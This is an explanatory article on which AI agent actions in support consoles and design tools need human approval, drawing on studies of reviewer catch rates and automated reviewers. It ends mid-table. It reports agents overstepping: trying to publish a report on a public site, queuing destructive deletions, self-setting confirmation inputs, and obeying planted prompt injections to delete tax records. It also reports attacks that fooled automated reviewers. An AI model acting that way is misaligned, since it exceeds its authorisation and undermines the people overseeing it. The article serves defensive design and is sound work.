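# Deciding which AI agent actions need human approval in support and design software

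## Agents, tools and the approval step

Companies' employees use support consoles to read and answer customers' messages, and designers use design tools to lay out screens and pages. The makers of both now build in AI agents, which are models that work towards a goal by using the program's own functions. An agent in a support console can look up an order, write a reply and send it. An agent in a design tool can describe a group of screens or redraw them. For each action, the makers must decide whether the agent may go ahead at once or must wait for a person to approve it.

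Usually, the agent may draft and summarise freely but needs approval before it sends or replaces anything. Drafts don't reach the customer and summaries don't change the document, so a designer or a representative (an employee who answers customers) can ignore a result they dislike. If the agent sends a reply promising a refund that the company does not owe, the customer reads the promise, and somebody must then either pay or apologise. If it replaces a selection, it removes a person's work from the page, and a colleague may build on the new version before anyone notices the loss. These mistakes are harder to correct, and they also affect people who never saw the agent at work.

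That reasoning gives only a default. A software maker still has to decide whether to require approval for a note that only colleagues can read, or for a two-dollar refund.

### What an agent does with a tool

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines an agent as a model with tools and instructions. It excludes simple chatbots and programs that only classify the sentiment of a message, because the model does not control the workflow in them. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* similarly defines an agent as a system that decides for itself how to reach the user's goal, rather than following a fixed script as older automation does. The agent repeatedly plans, acts and checks the result until it finishes or needs a person. A program that reads a support ticket, decides it needs the order history, fetches it and writes an answer is therefore an agent, but a button that sends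 the ticket to a model and shows a summary is not.

A tool is a function that the software offers to the agent. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a tool's definition includes a name, a description of when to use it and a specification of its inputs. For example, a tool named send_reply might take a ticket number and the text of a reply. A tool call is one use of the tool with particular inputs, such as sending a specific reply to the customer on ticket 4182. The software's maker can require approval for every send_reply call or only for certain calls, such as replies that mention money.

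Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived cracked. One turn of the loop then runs as follows.

1. The representative asks the agent to deal with the ticket. The console sends the model this request, the customer's message and the list of available tools.
2. The model chooses a tool. It needs to know what the customer bought, so it picks read_customer.
3. The model returns a tool call, a short piece of structured data with the tool's name and the customer's number in it.
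4. The console's own code looks up the record and sends back the result: one lamp, sixty dollars, delivered on Tuesday.
5. The model takes the next step, which may be a final answer or another call, such as draft_reply. In the second case the loop goes round again.

Between the third step and the fourth, the action has not happened yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own." It produces a request, and other code has to act on it. Even if a model writes "I have refunded the lamp", no money moves until the console runs issue_refund.

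### Where approval interrupts the loop

An approval step is a pause between the model proposing a tool call and the software running it. The console holds the proposed call and shows it to a reviewer, the person who decides whether to approve, edit or reject it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a support agent with a `cancel_order` tool. The developer adds `needsApproval: true` to the tool's definition. When the model calls the tool for order 123, the software records an interruption instead of cancelling the order, then resumes the same run once the reviewer has decided.

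An approval check in the console's code does not depend on the model following instructions. A maker could instead write "always ask before sending" into the agent's instructions, but this works only as long as the model follows them. A customer's message might contain text that the model treats as a new instruction from its user, a problem known as prompt injection.

The approval step depends on the product maker's own code running the tool. Anthropic runs a few tools on its own servers, including web search and a sandbox for executing code, and these calls have usually finished before the application sees the response. With the usual setup, a reviewer can't approve each call before it runs, so the maker has to decide earlier whether to offer the tool at all.

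Actions fall into three groups. A free action runs without approval. A gated action runs only after a person approves it. A blocked action does not run even if the user would approve it. Commercial products already offer all three settings. In Claude, Anthropic's assistant, the owner of a company account can set each action in a connected service to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and individual users cannot override the choice. A company might let Claude search and summarise email but block it from sending any. For individual users, Anthropic suggests letting Claude read a calendar freely but requiring approval before it sends someone an invitation.

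Developers tend to give blocking too little attention. If they consider only whether an action needs approval, they will ask busy reviewers to decide on actions that nobody should be approving. The simplest way to block an action is to leave its tool off the agent's list. A support agent without a delete_customer tool cannot propose that call, so no reviewer can approve it by mistake.

### Who sets the rule

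OpenAI invites other companies to build the harness of Codex, its coding agent, into their own products, including customer-support consoles. The harness is the software around the model that keeps track of the conversation, runs the agent loop and handles requests for approval. OpenAI trains the model and supplies the harness, but the host application, meaning the product that contains the agent, decides which tools the agent can reach and "which actions require approval" (Bonamy and Choi, 2026, *Codex as a platform*). When a call needs a decision, the Codex server sends a request to the host application and pauses the turn, according to OpenAI's *Unlocking the Codex harness*.

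Bonamy and Choi illustrate this with Relay, a sample application that puts an agent beside a dashboard of shipments. The user starts by selecting a delayed shipment and clicking an action such as "Compare recovery", rather than writing a prompt. The application passes the relevant details to the agent, which fetches the latest data through the application's tools and explains the options without asking for approval. Rebooking the shipment requires a person's approval, after which the tool changes the record and the dashboard refreshes. Because the shipments are fictional, Relay doesn't show whether reviewers in a real freight office would catch a bad rebooking. The pattern still applies to both products here with little change. The agent can investigate and compare options freely, but it needs approval before taking a step that commits someone to something.

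It makes sense to leave the rule with the host, because the maker of a company's console knows whether a "note" there stays among staff or also appears on the customer's page, and OpenAI has no way to know.

Developers can easily overlook this responsibility because the toolkits come with defaults. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, which covers agents that run on Anthropic's servers, prebuilt tools run without confirmation unless the developer changes the setting. Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside services, wait for approval by default, so that a tool added to the service later does not run unreviewed. Neither default covers custom tools, which run in the product's own code, so the application must determine whether to run each call. Nearly everything specific to a support console or a design tool is custom.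 A developer whose code executes every call it receives has let all of those actions run without approval, perhaps without having discussed it.

Many software makers leave part of the decision about approval to their customers. Auto assist, an AI helper in Zendesk's support console, writes suggested replies where the representative would type. According to Zendesk's *About auto assist*, a representative must approve each suggestion before it goes to the customer. But an administrator may approve some actions in advance, such as checking the status of an order, and auto assist then performs them without waiting for the representative and logs them in the ticket. Zendesk lets administrators do this for any custom action in the company's written procedures, and warns that the feature carries some risk. Custom actions can modify a company's internal systems as well as query them, so auto assist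 could be set up to change a customer's account without a representative's approval, even though it still needs that approval to send a reply. Webex gives administrators of its contact-centre software a similar choice between a "moderated" mode, in which the representative reviews the collected information and clicks to approve, and an "unmoderated" mode, in which the action runs automatically. Webex recommends the moderated mode for high-stakes actions and sensitive data.

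### Two example products

Two imagined products, a support console and a design tool, illustrate the choices. The console resembles the products just described, and its agent has six tools.

| Tool | What one call does | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| search_tickets | Finds earlier tickets by customer, order or keyword | Nothing |
| read_customer | Fetches a customer's contact details and orders | Nothing |
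| draft_reply | Puts a suggested answer in the reply box | Unsent text, which the representative can edit or delete |
| add_internal_note | Adds a comment to the ticket for colleagues | The ticket, as staff see it |
| send_reply | Sends a text to the customer | The customer's inbox |
| issue_refund | Returns money to the customer | The customer's account and the company's |

The design tool has real counterparts too. Figma, a widely used program for designing interfaces, announced an agent on 20 May 2026 that creates new screens, modifies existing designs and automates repetitive tasks from written prompts, according to Design Compass' *Figma Unveils AI Agent Inside Canvas* (2026). Figma already had integrations that carried designs to and from code, but The Next Web's *Figma builds its own AI assistant that can design alongside you* points out that the new assistant takes part in the designing,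 which puts it among other people's work. The agent in the imagined design tool also has six tools.

| Tool | What one call does | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| summarise_selection | Reads the selected elements and returns a description | Nothing |
| add_comment | Pins a comment to a spot in the file | The file's comments, which teammates see |
| create_variant | Copies the selection and alters the copy | The page, which gains a second version beside the first |
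| replace_selection | Puts a new design where the selected one was | The original, which leaves the page |
| edit_shared_component | Alters a master element, such as a button, that many files reuse | Every file that uses the element |
| publish | Releases the current version outside the team | What outsiders see |

OpenAI's practical guide separates data tools, which retrieve information, from action tools, which change a record or send a message. By that division, search_tickets, read_customer and summarise_selection are data tools and the other nine are action tools. The division doesn't settle which tools need approval, since draft_reply is an action tool that shouldn't need it. OpenAI's advice on action tools also varies between documents. The practical guide recommends human oversight for actions that are sensitive, irreversible or high in stakes, such as cancelling orders, authorising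 large refunds or making payments, and only until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. *Guardrails and human review* recommends pausing before side effects, the changes that a call leaves behind, and its examples include plain edits. A design-tool maker who followed it strictly would require approval for create_variant, which harms nothing. Under the practical guide, the same maker might let replace_selection run without approval because the designer can undo it. Neither answer can be trusted until reversibility, reach and the other criteria have been worked out.

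### Asking too seldom and asking too often

A maker can go wrong in two ways, the first of which is to let an action run that a person would have stopped. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article about its programming agent, describes several such cases from inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, the agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. An automated check stopped both before they ran. Anthropic chose these examples to recommend that check, so they can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen. In the first case, the agent was still pursuing its assigned task, but in a way nobody had thought to block. A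 support agent that fails to attach a file to an internal note could similarly turn to send_reply if it can call that tool without approval.

The opposite error is to ask for approval of every action. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* observes that when a task takes dozens of actions, repeated prompts cause friction and users sometimes tune them out. Users approve 97% of the prompts in Claude Code. Willison (2026), a software developer and independent blogger, worries about agents deleting the wrong files or clearing a live database, but he writes that asking people to click "OK" every few steps is "clearly not going to result in safe behavior".

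Asking for approval too often makes review less effective as well as slower. Suppose a representative handles sixty tickets a day, and on each one the agent searches, reads the customer's record, drafts a reply and sends it. If the console requires approval for all four actions, it produces 240 requests a day, 180 of them for steps that don't affect the customer. The sixty proposed replies are mixed in with these and have the same approval button. Requiring approval only for sending would cut the requests to sixty, and may still let fewer bad replies through.

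## What a human approval catches and what it costs

An approval step is worth its interruptions only if it has a good catch rate, the share of the agent's bad actions that reviewers stop. Holding replies for approval prevents most of the harm if representatives stop nine in ten of the wrong replies an agent proposes. If they stop one in ten, customers still receive nearly all the wrong replies, and representatives have spent time reviewing every reply.

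Research on security warnings gave reason to expect a low rate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2010 field experiment which found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when these resemble familiar boilerplate. A 2012 study of Android phones found that few users noticed or understood the permissions they granted when installing an app. People also pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. In work with agents, the same effect is called approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from approving many requests, nearly all of them harmless. But a 2013 study of browser warnings found that their effect also depended heavily on their design.

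### The study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct measurement of how often users of coding agents approve dangerous commands. It was making auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's calls in place of the user, the default in Claude Code, and it wanted to compare users with that model. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved.

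The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. It let through only 6 that testers stopped. Adding a tester after the automated reviewer would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

The testers also got worse as they went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may be because testers who click without reading get through requests faster, so more of them reach the fiftieth. The early figure matters more for a product maker, because testers with little time to grow tired still approved five out of six dangerous commands. On these numbers, a maker who only reduced the number of requests could not expect testers to stop much more than 17% of dangerous commands.

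The 13.6% figure may not apply to other products, for several reasons. Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers had no project at risk, so a careless approval did them no harm. Shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, are terse and hard to read even for people who use them daily. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones either reviewer would have refused. However, the design favoured the testers in one way, because people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated.

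Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using data from customers who had agreed to share it. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These percentages don't apply to sessions in general, and because users choose their own mode, the two groups may have differed in their projects or skill. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in the experiment.

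### Why a high approval rate proves little

A perfect reviewer would approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless, so the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users doesn't prove that nobody reads the requests. OpenAI's Codex has an automated reviewer that judges any action that would leave the sandbox, the closed area where the agent may work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives, a higher rate than that of the Claude Code users, even though it doesn't get tired or rushed.

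Developers' own accounts suggest that they pay more attention to some requests than others. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. The pattern is still plausible, and it means that an overall approval rate combines careless approvals of file reads with considered decisions about deletions.

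Anthropic reports that the same users who refuse 3% of single requests refuse 39% of the plans Claude presents to them. Users often refuse a plan only because they want something done differently, so 39% isn't a catch rate. It does show that people will say no when the question is in ordinary language and about something they have an opinion on. In both respects, a customer reply is more like a plan than a shell command.

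If representatives approve 97% of proposed replies, the software maker still knows almost nothing about whether they would stop the wrong ones. To measure how often reviewers catch bad requests, someone has to plant some or search past approvals for those the reviewers missed.

### What the requests cost

Every approval request takes time and breaks concentration. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that constant approval defeats the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third of their survey respondents said they had grown less careful over time.

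Many users go further and turn the requests off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks disabled. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run practically any program it can write.

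Turning off approval requests removes the ones for dangerous actions as well as routine ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. People file reports when something has gone wrong, so these numbers don't measure the risk of an average session, but they do show how asking too often can end in no review at all. A representative who has to approve every search will soon ask an administrator for a way to approve everything, and send_reply may then run without review too.

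### Tests on everyday tasks

Independent researchers have tested reviewers on work closer to a support desk, and the people in their studies mostly did better than Anthropic's testers.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands, in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven and blocked 60%. Blocking 60% is far better than 13.6%, although some of the seven were hardly harmful. In this group, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while only 21% let it post publicly that they were away.

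For another group in the same study, a model approved 8 harmless actions without asking and referred the other 10, including all 7 oversteps. These participants reviewed 10 requests instead of 18 but did not catch more oversteps. They blocked 53.9% of them, compared with 59.6% for the people who decided on every action. The sessions took about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to tire, and the result might differ over a long shift.

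Better information seemed to help. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, drawn from email, shared documents and purchasing. Half of the requests were unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Text in a supplier's note misleads the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into a file and asking to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who sees only the last step.

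Volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests when shown a conventional prompt, and 24% when the screen repeated the user's instruction and stated what the action would do, given everything before it. A plain log of events in time order lowered the figure to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from having the facts. The study was too small to establish that arranging those facts around the consequence helped further. With the fuller screen, volunteers also approved fewer harmless requests (86% instead of 92%), and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, whereas a support representative may see hundreds of good replies before a wrong one, so real reviewers will probably do worse.

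People who don't expect trouble often miss it. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants carried out realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. With only a standing notice about risks, 8.6% noticed anything wrong. An alert that interrupted the work raised this to 25%. The alert helped much more where checking was easy. Detection rose from 6.3% to 40% on a cover-letter task, but only from 9.3% to 15% on an email task where participants had to work out whether messages were genuine. These rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because noticing a problem is different from refusing a request. But the email result suggests that a pop-up in a support console won't do much if the representative can't easily check the request.

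A maker can't rely on reviewers to know when they have looked hard enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 programmers agent-written code that sometimes contained a defect the standard checks did not reveal. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Seeing the agent fail seemed to help them find defects, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a visible failure and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though these samples are very small. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for following an agent's steps and found that it raised users' confidence, especially when they were wrong. People may therefore miss many errors with a review screen they like.

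### How an automated reviewer decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the automated reviewer in detail. A proposed call goes through up to three stages.

1. An allow-list passes calls that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, along with narrow exceptions that the user has set. Edits inside the project folder also pass, because programmers can inspect and reverse them with version control.
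2. A fast filter gives each remaining call a single yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter blocks a call, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

When a call is blocked, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over.

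The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a claim such as "the user already approved this" might persuade the reviewer, and it removes the results of tool calls because they can carry prompt injections. The reviewer then judges whether the user authorised the action. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

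In results from March 2026, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and 10 of them are dangerous. At these rates, the reviewer stops about 8 of the 10 and also blocks about 40 harmless calls, so five out of six blocks are mistakes. This is tolerable because a mistaken block usually leads to just one retry. The fast filter alone would stop about 9 dangerous calls but block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the reasoning stage lets through roughly one more dangerous call but prevents about 800 mistaken blocks. A person who caught dangerous calls at the testers' rate would stop one or two of the 10.

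In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Such cases would be common in a support console, where "Sort this out for her" might or might not authorise issue_refund.

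OpenAI's results look similar. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no review. Manual approval would interrupt the user for each of the other 720. The automated reviewer approves 713 and denies 7, and only 3 of those end with a question to the user. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial test cases of overstepping. However, OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving actions, and the company warns against treating it as a guarantee.

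In a less favorable outside test, *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode on 682 coding tasks that invite some specific harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks, compared with 19.7% with no approval. They used other companies' models for both the agent and the reviewer, so the result is better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's product. But the test did identify a real weakness, which is that a reviewer that reads only the command can't always tell what it will do. For example, "make clean" may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command only names. Their own system first runs each command in a sealed copy of the project and shows the reviewer what changed, which cut the rate of harm to 6.7%.

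Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's auto mode with artificial cases. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Models, like people, seem to review an action better when they can see what it will do.

### Replies and pictures

An automated reviewer built to Anthropic's pattern would struggle to review the cracked lamp case. If the agent proposed a reply promising a full refund, the reviewer would get the representative's request and the text of the reply, but not the order record, which came back from a tool call. It therefore couldn't check whether the company owes the money. A maker could supply the record from the company's own database and still withhold the customer's message, which could carry a prompt injection. But the reviewer would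 then have to judge whether a reply is true and fits company policy, and the published error rates don't measure how well it does that.

The representative reviewing a draft may already know the answer. The closest evidence on how well such people check drafts comes from medicine, where doctors receive AI-drafted replies to their patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of these drafts. In live trials, clinicians seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they sent. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes one live study of 10,679 replies in which clinicians with access to drafts spent more time reading, took the same time to reply and sent longer replies. Doctors rewrote much of the drafts' substance but kept the pleasantries.

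So people do read a message when they know the subject and sign it, whereas Anthropic's testers seem not to have read their commands. Reading takes time, and in that study it took up whatever time the drafts might have saved. People can also edit a draft without catching its errors. A doctor can fix the tone of a reply and miss a wrong dose, and a representative can shorten an apology but leave in a refund that nobody owes. The catch rate for customer replies is probably well above 13.6%, but these studies don't measure it.

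An experiment with radiologists gives a reason not to assume that experts using design tools will see an error just because it is on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Among inexperienced readers it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Comparing two versions of a checkout page is much easier than reading a mammogram, and a designer will see at once that a button has turned green. But the designer may overlook a missing line of legal text or a price that has changed by one digit.

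### Replacing the requests or improving them

Two different conclusions follow from this evidence, and each has serious advocates.

Anthropic has concluded that an automated reviewer should take over most approval requests. In October 2026 the company announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, including apps for work other than programming. By 12 November it was the starting mode of interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Agents that other developers build with Anthropic's toolkit still start with manual approval, so a developer who wants auto mode has to turn it on. The case for turning it on is that the model caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as human reviewers, and did not get worse with time, on the only task where anyone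 has compared them directly. The published data concern Claude Code, however, so they don't establish that the reviewer is equally good at judging emails or calendar changes.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue for keeping people in the decision and designing their part better. They found approval requests in 15 of the 21 agent products they surveyed. Their main argument is that users' instructions are vague, and whether an action is acceptable often depends on facts the user never wrote down, which no model can recover, however capable it becomes. They add that an attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool the model that guards it. Their survey, from April 2026, counted no product that relied on a model to judge the user's intent, but that finding is out of date now that Anthropic and OpenAI have reviewers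 that do this. The argument about missing facts still stands, and it matches the misses Anthropic found, where the reviewer misjudged what the user had agreed to. It is weaker as a defence of approval requests in their usual form, because the only person who knows what was intended may still click "approve" without reading.

The better choice depends on who has the relevant facts. For a shell command, the user often has little information that the model lacks, and reads the command less carefully. For a refund, the representative may know that this customer has already had two, or that a manager made an exception yesterday. Asking the representative to approve refunds is worthwhile if the requests are few and quick to check. The evidence for making requests quick to check is stronger than the evidence for limiting their number, since fresh reviewers did badly in Anthropic's study and Yan's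 participants gained nothing from a shorter list. But the two are linked, because reviewers can look longer at a request only if the software maker saves them time elsewhere.

On the sixty-ticket day, 240 requests with a plain prompt would take roughly 64 minutes, at the 16 seconds each that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers needed. Sixty requests with the fuller screen, at 33 seconds each, would take 33 minutes. A representative could spend twice as long on each reply and still save about half an hour.

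A maker can also use both kinds of reviewer, with the automated one screening calls and a person deciding the few that matter most. Anthropic's advice comes close to this. Although it measured how little its testers caught, the company still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Its engineers had earlier written that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". A reviewer with one large refund to decide, and the order history beside it, has a fair chance of being careful, but probably not after approving two hundred searches.

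## Listing the actions and splitting those that mix risks

To save reviewers' attention for large refunds, a maker first needs a complete list of what the agent can do. Tool names are a poor guide to this. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to find destructive tools in public code projects, using clues such as the word "delete" in a tool's name or a warning in its description. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. When they had AI models go through 40 of the projects in full, the models found 319 destructive tools. The program had missed 131 of these entirely and listed another 134 without recognising them as destructive.

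### Writing the inventory

OpenAI's *Define tools*, a guide for developers who connect their products to ChatGPT and Codex, recommends starting from users' goals and identifying the reads, writes and external actions each goal requires. The developer then records details about each tool, including the access it needs, the data or outside state it can change, and the errors the model can recover from. For decisions about approval, the developer should also record who sees the result, because a note for colleagues and a note on the customer's page may make the same change to the database but reach different people.

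The work goes in this order.

1. List every tool the agent can call, including those from connected services and those nobody expects it to use. An agent whose first attempt fails may try any of them.
2. For each tool, write down what it reads, what it changes, what it sends and who can see the result.
3. Run the tool in a test workspace and correct the entry.
4. Split any tool whose uses need different rules.

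Suppose the makers of the two example products had started with fewer, broader tools. Part of their inventory might look like this.

| Tool | Reads | Changes | Sends | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reply_to_customer | The ticket | The reply box, or the conversation with the customer | Nothing, or an email | The representative, or the customer |
| issue_refund | The order | The customer's account and the company's | A payment | The customer and the finance team |
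| rewrite_selection | The selected elements | The page, by adding a version or removing the original | Nothing | Everyone with access to the file |
| summarise_selection | The selected elements | Nothing | The selection, to whichever model writes the summary | The designer |

An "or" in a row of the list usually means the tool does two jobs and needs splitting. The list can also reveal missing tools. OpenAI advises developers to look for information that users need before taking an action. In the support console, read_customer returns contact details and orders but not earlier refunds, so neither the agent nor the representative can easily check whether the customer has already had one. The maker should fix that before deciding who approves refunds.

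### Splitting a tool

OpenAI tells developers to split operations "when they have different permissions, safety risks, or confirmation requirements". The tool reply_to_customer takes a ticket number, a text and a mode, "draft" or "send", and the two modes differ in all three ways. On the sixty-ticket day, the agent calls the tool twice per ticket, once in each mode. If the maker requires approval for every call, the representative gets 120 requests, half of them for drafts that no customer will see, but if the maker requires none, sixty replies go out without review. Splitting the tool into draft_reply and send_reply lets the maker require approval only for the sixty replies that are sent.

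Settings such as "Always allow" and "Needs approval" often apply to a whole tool. If one tool both drafts and sends replies, a representative who clicks "don't ask again" on a draft could also let the agent send replies without approval. In code the maker controls, the console can avoid this by checking the mode and asking only when it is "send". Separate tools also let a cautious company take send_reply off the agent's list and keep the drafts. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* likewise recommends focused operations over one tool with many unrelated modes.

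Some makers keep a single tool and add an input such as `confirm=true`, without which the tool won't run. The model fills in this input itself, so it doesn't ensure that a person approves the action. Yao and colleagues tested such a tool with five low-cost models. The user asked the agent to delete one note, but the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete the user's tax records too. Even when the planted text didn't mention the confirmation input, the models tried to delete the tax records 169 times and succeeded 127 times, having set the input themselves. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never followed the planted instruction, but in 135 of 160 runs it set the confirmation input on its first call to delete the requested note, without asking the user.

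The design tool's rewrite_selection has a different problem because it generates the new design while it runs, from an instruction such as "make this checkout form shorter". If the maker requires approval first, the designer has no design to look at and can only approve the instruction they just wrote. Without approval, the tool replaces the original before the designer has seen the new design.

The remedy is to separate proposing a change from applying it. The agent first calls create_variant, which puts a new version beside the original. After the designer compares the two, the agent calls replace_selection with the chosen version as an input, so the designer approves a finished design instead of an instruction.

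Actions can be split too finely. OpenAI also tells developers to group operations that form one coherent action, and to test whether tools with similar descriptions confuse the model. Separate tools for changing a font and changing a colour would lengthen the list without changing any decision about approval. Refunds of two dollars and two hundred dollars may need different rules, but a single refund tool with a limit on the amount can handle both.

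### Finding hidden side effects

Splitting actions by risk depends on an accurate list of what each tool does, which may be more than its maker intended. If the support console saves drafts in a shared ticket, a colleague may mistake the output of draft_reply for a finished answer and send it. A tool that marks tickets as solved may change a single field, but that change may trigger an automatic email telling the customer that the case is closed. In the design tool, add_comment may notify everyone who follows the file, including the client.

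Even a tool that changes nothing can send data outside the company. For example, summarise_selection may send an unreleased design to another company's model to write its summary. If the agent already runs on that company's model, the tool adds no new recipient, because the agent's model reads the selection anyway. If the tool uses a different service, the design goes somewhere the designer may not expect.

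OpenAI's *Plugins* guidelines state that "Side effects should never be hidden or implicit", but a tool's author can't always see them. The author can read the code to find where the console saves a draft and which services receive a selection, but won't find the email about the solved ticket there if an administrator at the customer's company created the rule that sends it.

The maker therefore has to run the tools and check what they do. For the console, this means creating a ticket for a test customer whose inbox the maker can open, calling each tool once, and then checking the inbox and a colleague's view of the ticket. For the design tool, it means inviting a test client to a file and checking what the client receives. Both tests should also record which outside addresses the software contacts. The maker should repeat them with a copy of a real customer's settings, since a fresh test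 account lacks the automatic rules that companies add over the years.

It also helps to undo each action and see what remains. Deleting a comment, for example, doesn't recall the email that announced it. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a supplier who acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it, so the withdrawal doesn't undo what the supplier did.

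When a maker finds a hidden effect, the best remedy is often to remove it. The console can keep drafts private until the representative shares them, and the design tool can let the agent comment without notifying clients. If the effect is useful, the maker can split the tool, for example by separating changing a ticket's priority from closing it. If neither is practical, the rule for the tool has to account for its most serious effect.

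An inventory of outside services also goes out of date. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found that the official registry of services that offer tools to agents keeps no versions of tool definitions, so it doesn't record changes in what a tool does. Judging only by the details the registry does track, 40.6% of services with more than one version had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier. A service's own descriptions may also be wrong, and *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) advises application builders to check them for consistency before giving the tools to a model. A maker should repeat the tests whenever a connected service changes, and at intervals even if no change has been announced.

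### The four behaviour labels

A maker can record part of the inventory in a form that other software can read. The Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting tools to agents, has four yes-or-no labels, called annotations, that describe a tool's behaviour. The program that offers the tools, called a server, attaches the labels, and the application containing the agent can use them when deciding whether to ask for approval. The protocol's schema defines them as follows.

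| Label | What "yes" means | If the label is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | Assume no |
| Destructive | The tool may make destructive changes, and doesn't only add things | Assume yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | Assume no |
| Open-world | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside entities, as web search does | Assume yes |

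The destructive and idempotent labels matter only for tools that are not read-only. The defaults are deliberately cautious, so an application that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as one that may delete data, do further damage if repeated, and contact outside parties.

Labelling four of the example tools turns out to be harder than the definitions suggest.

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open-world |
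|---|---|---|---|---|
| draft_reply | No | No (disputed) | No (disputed) | No |
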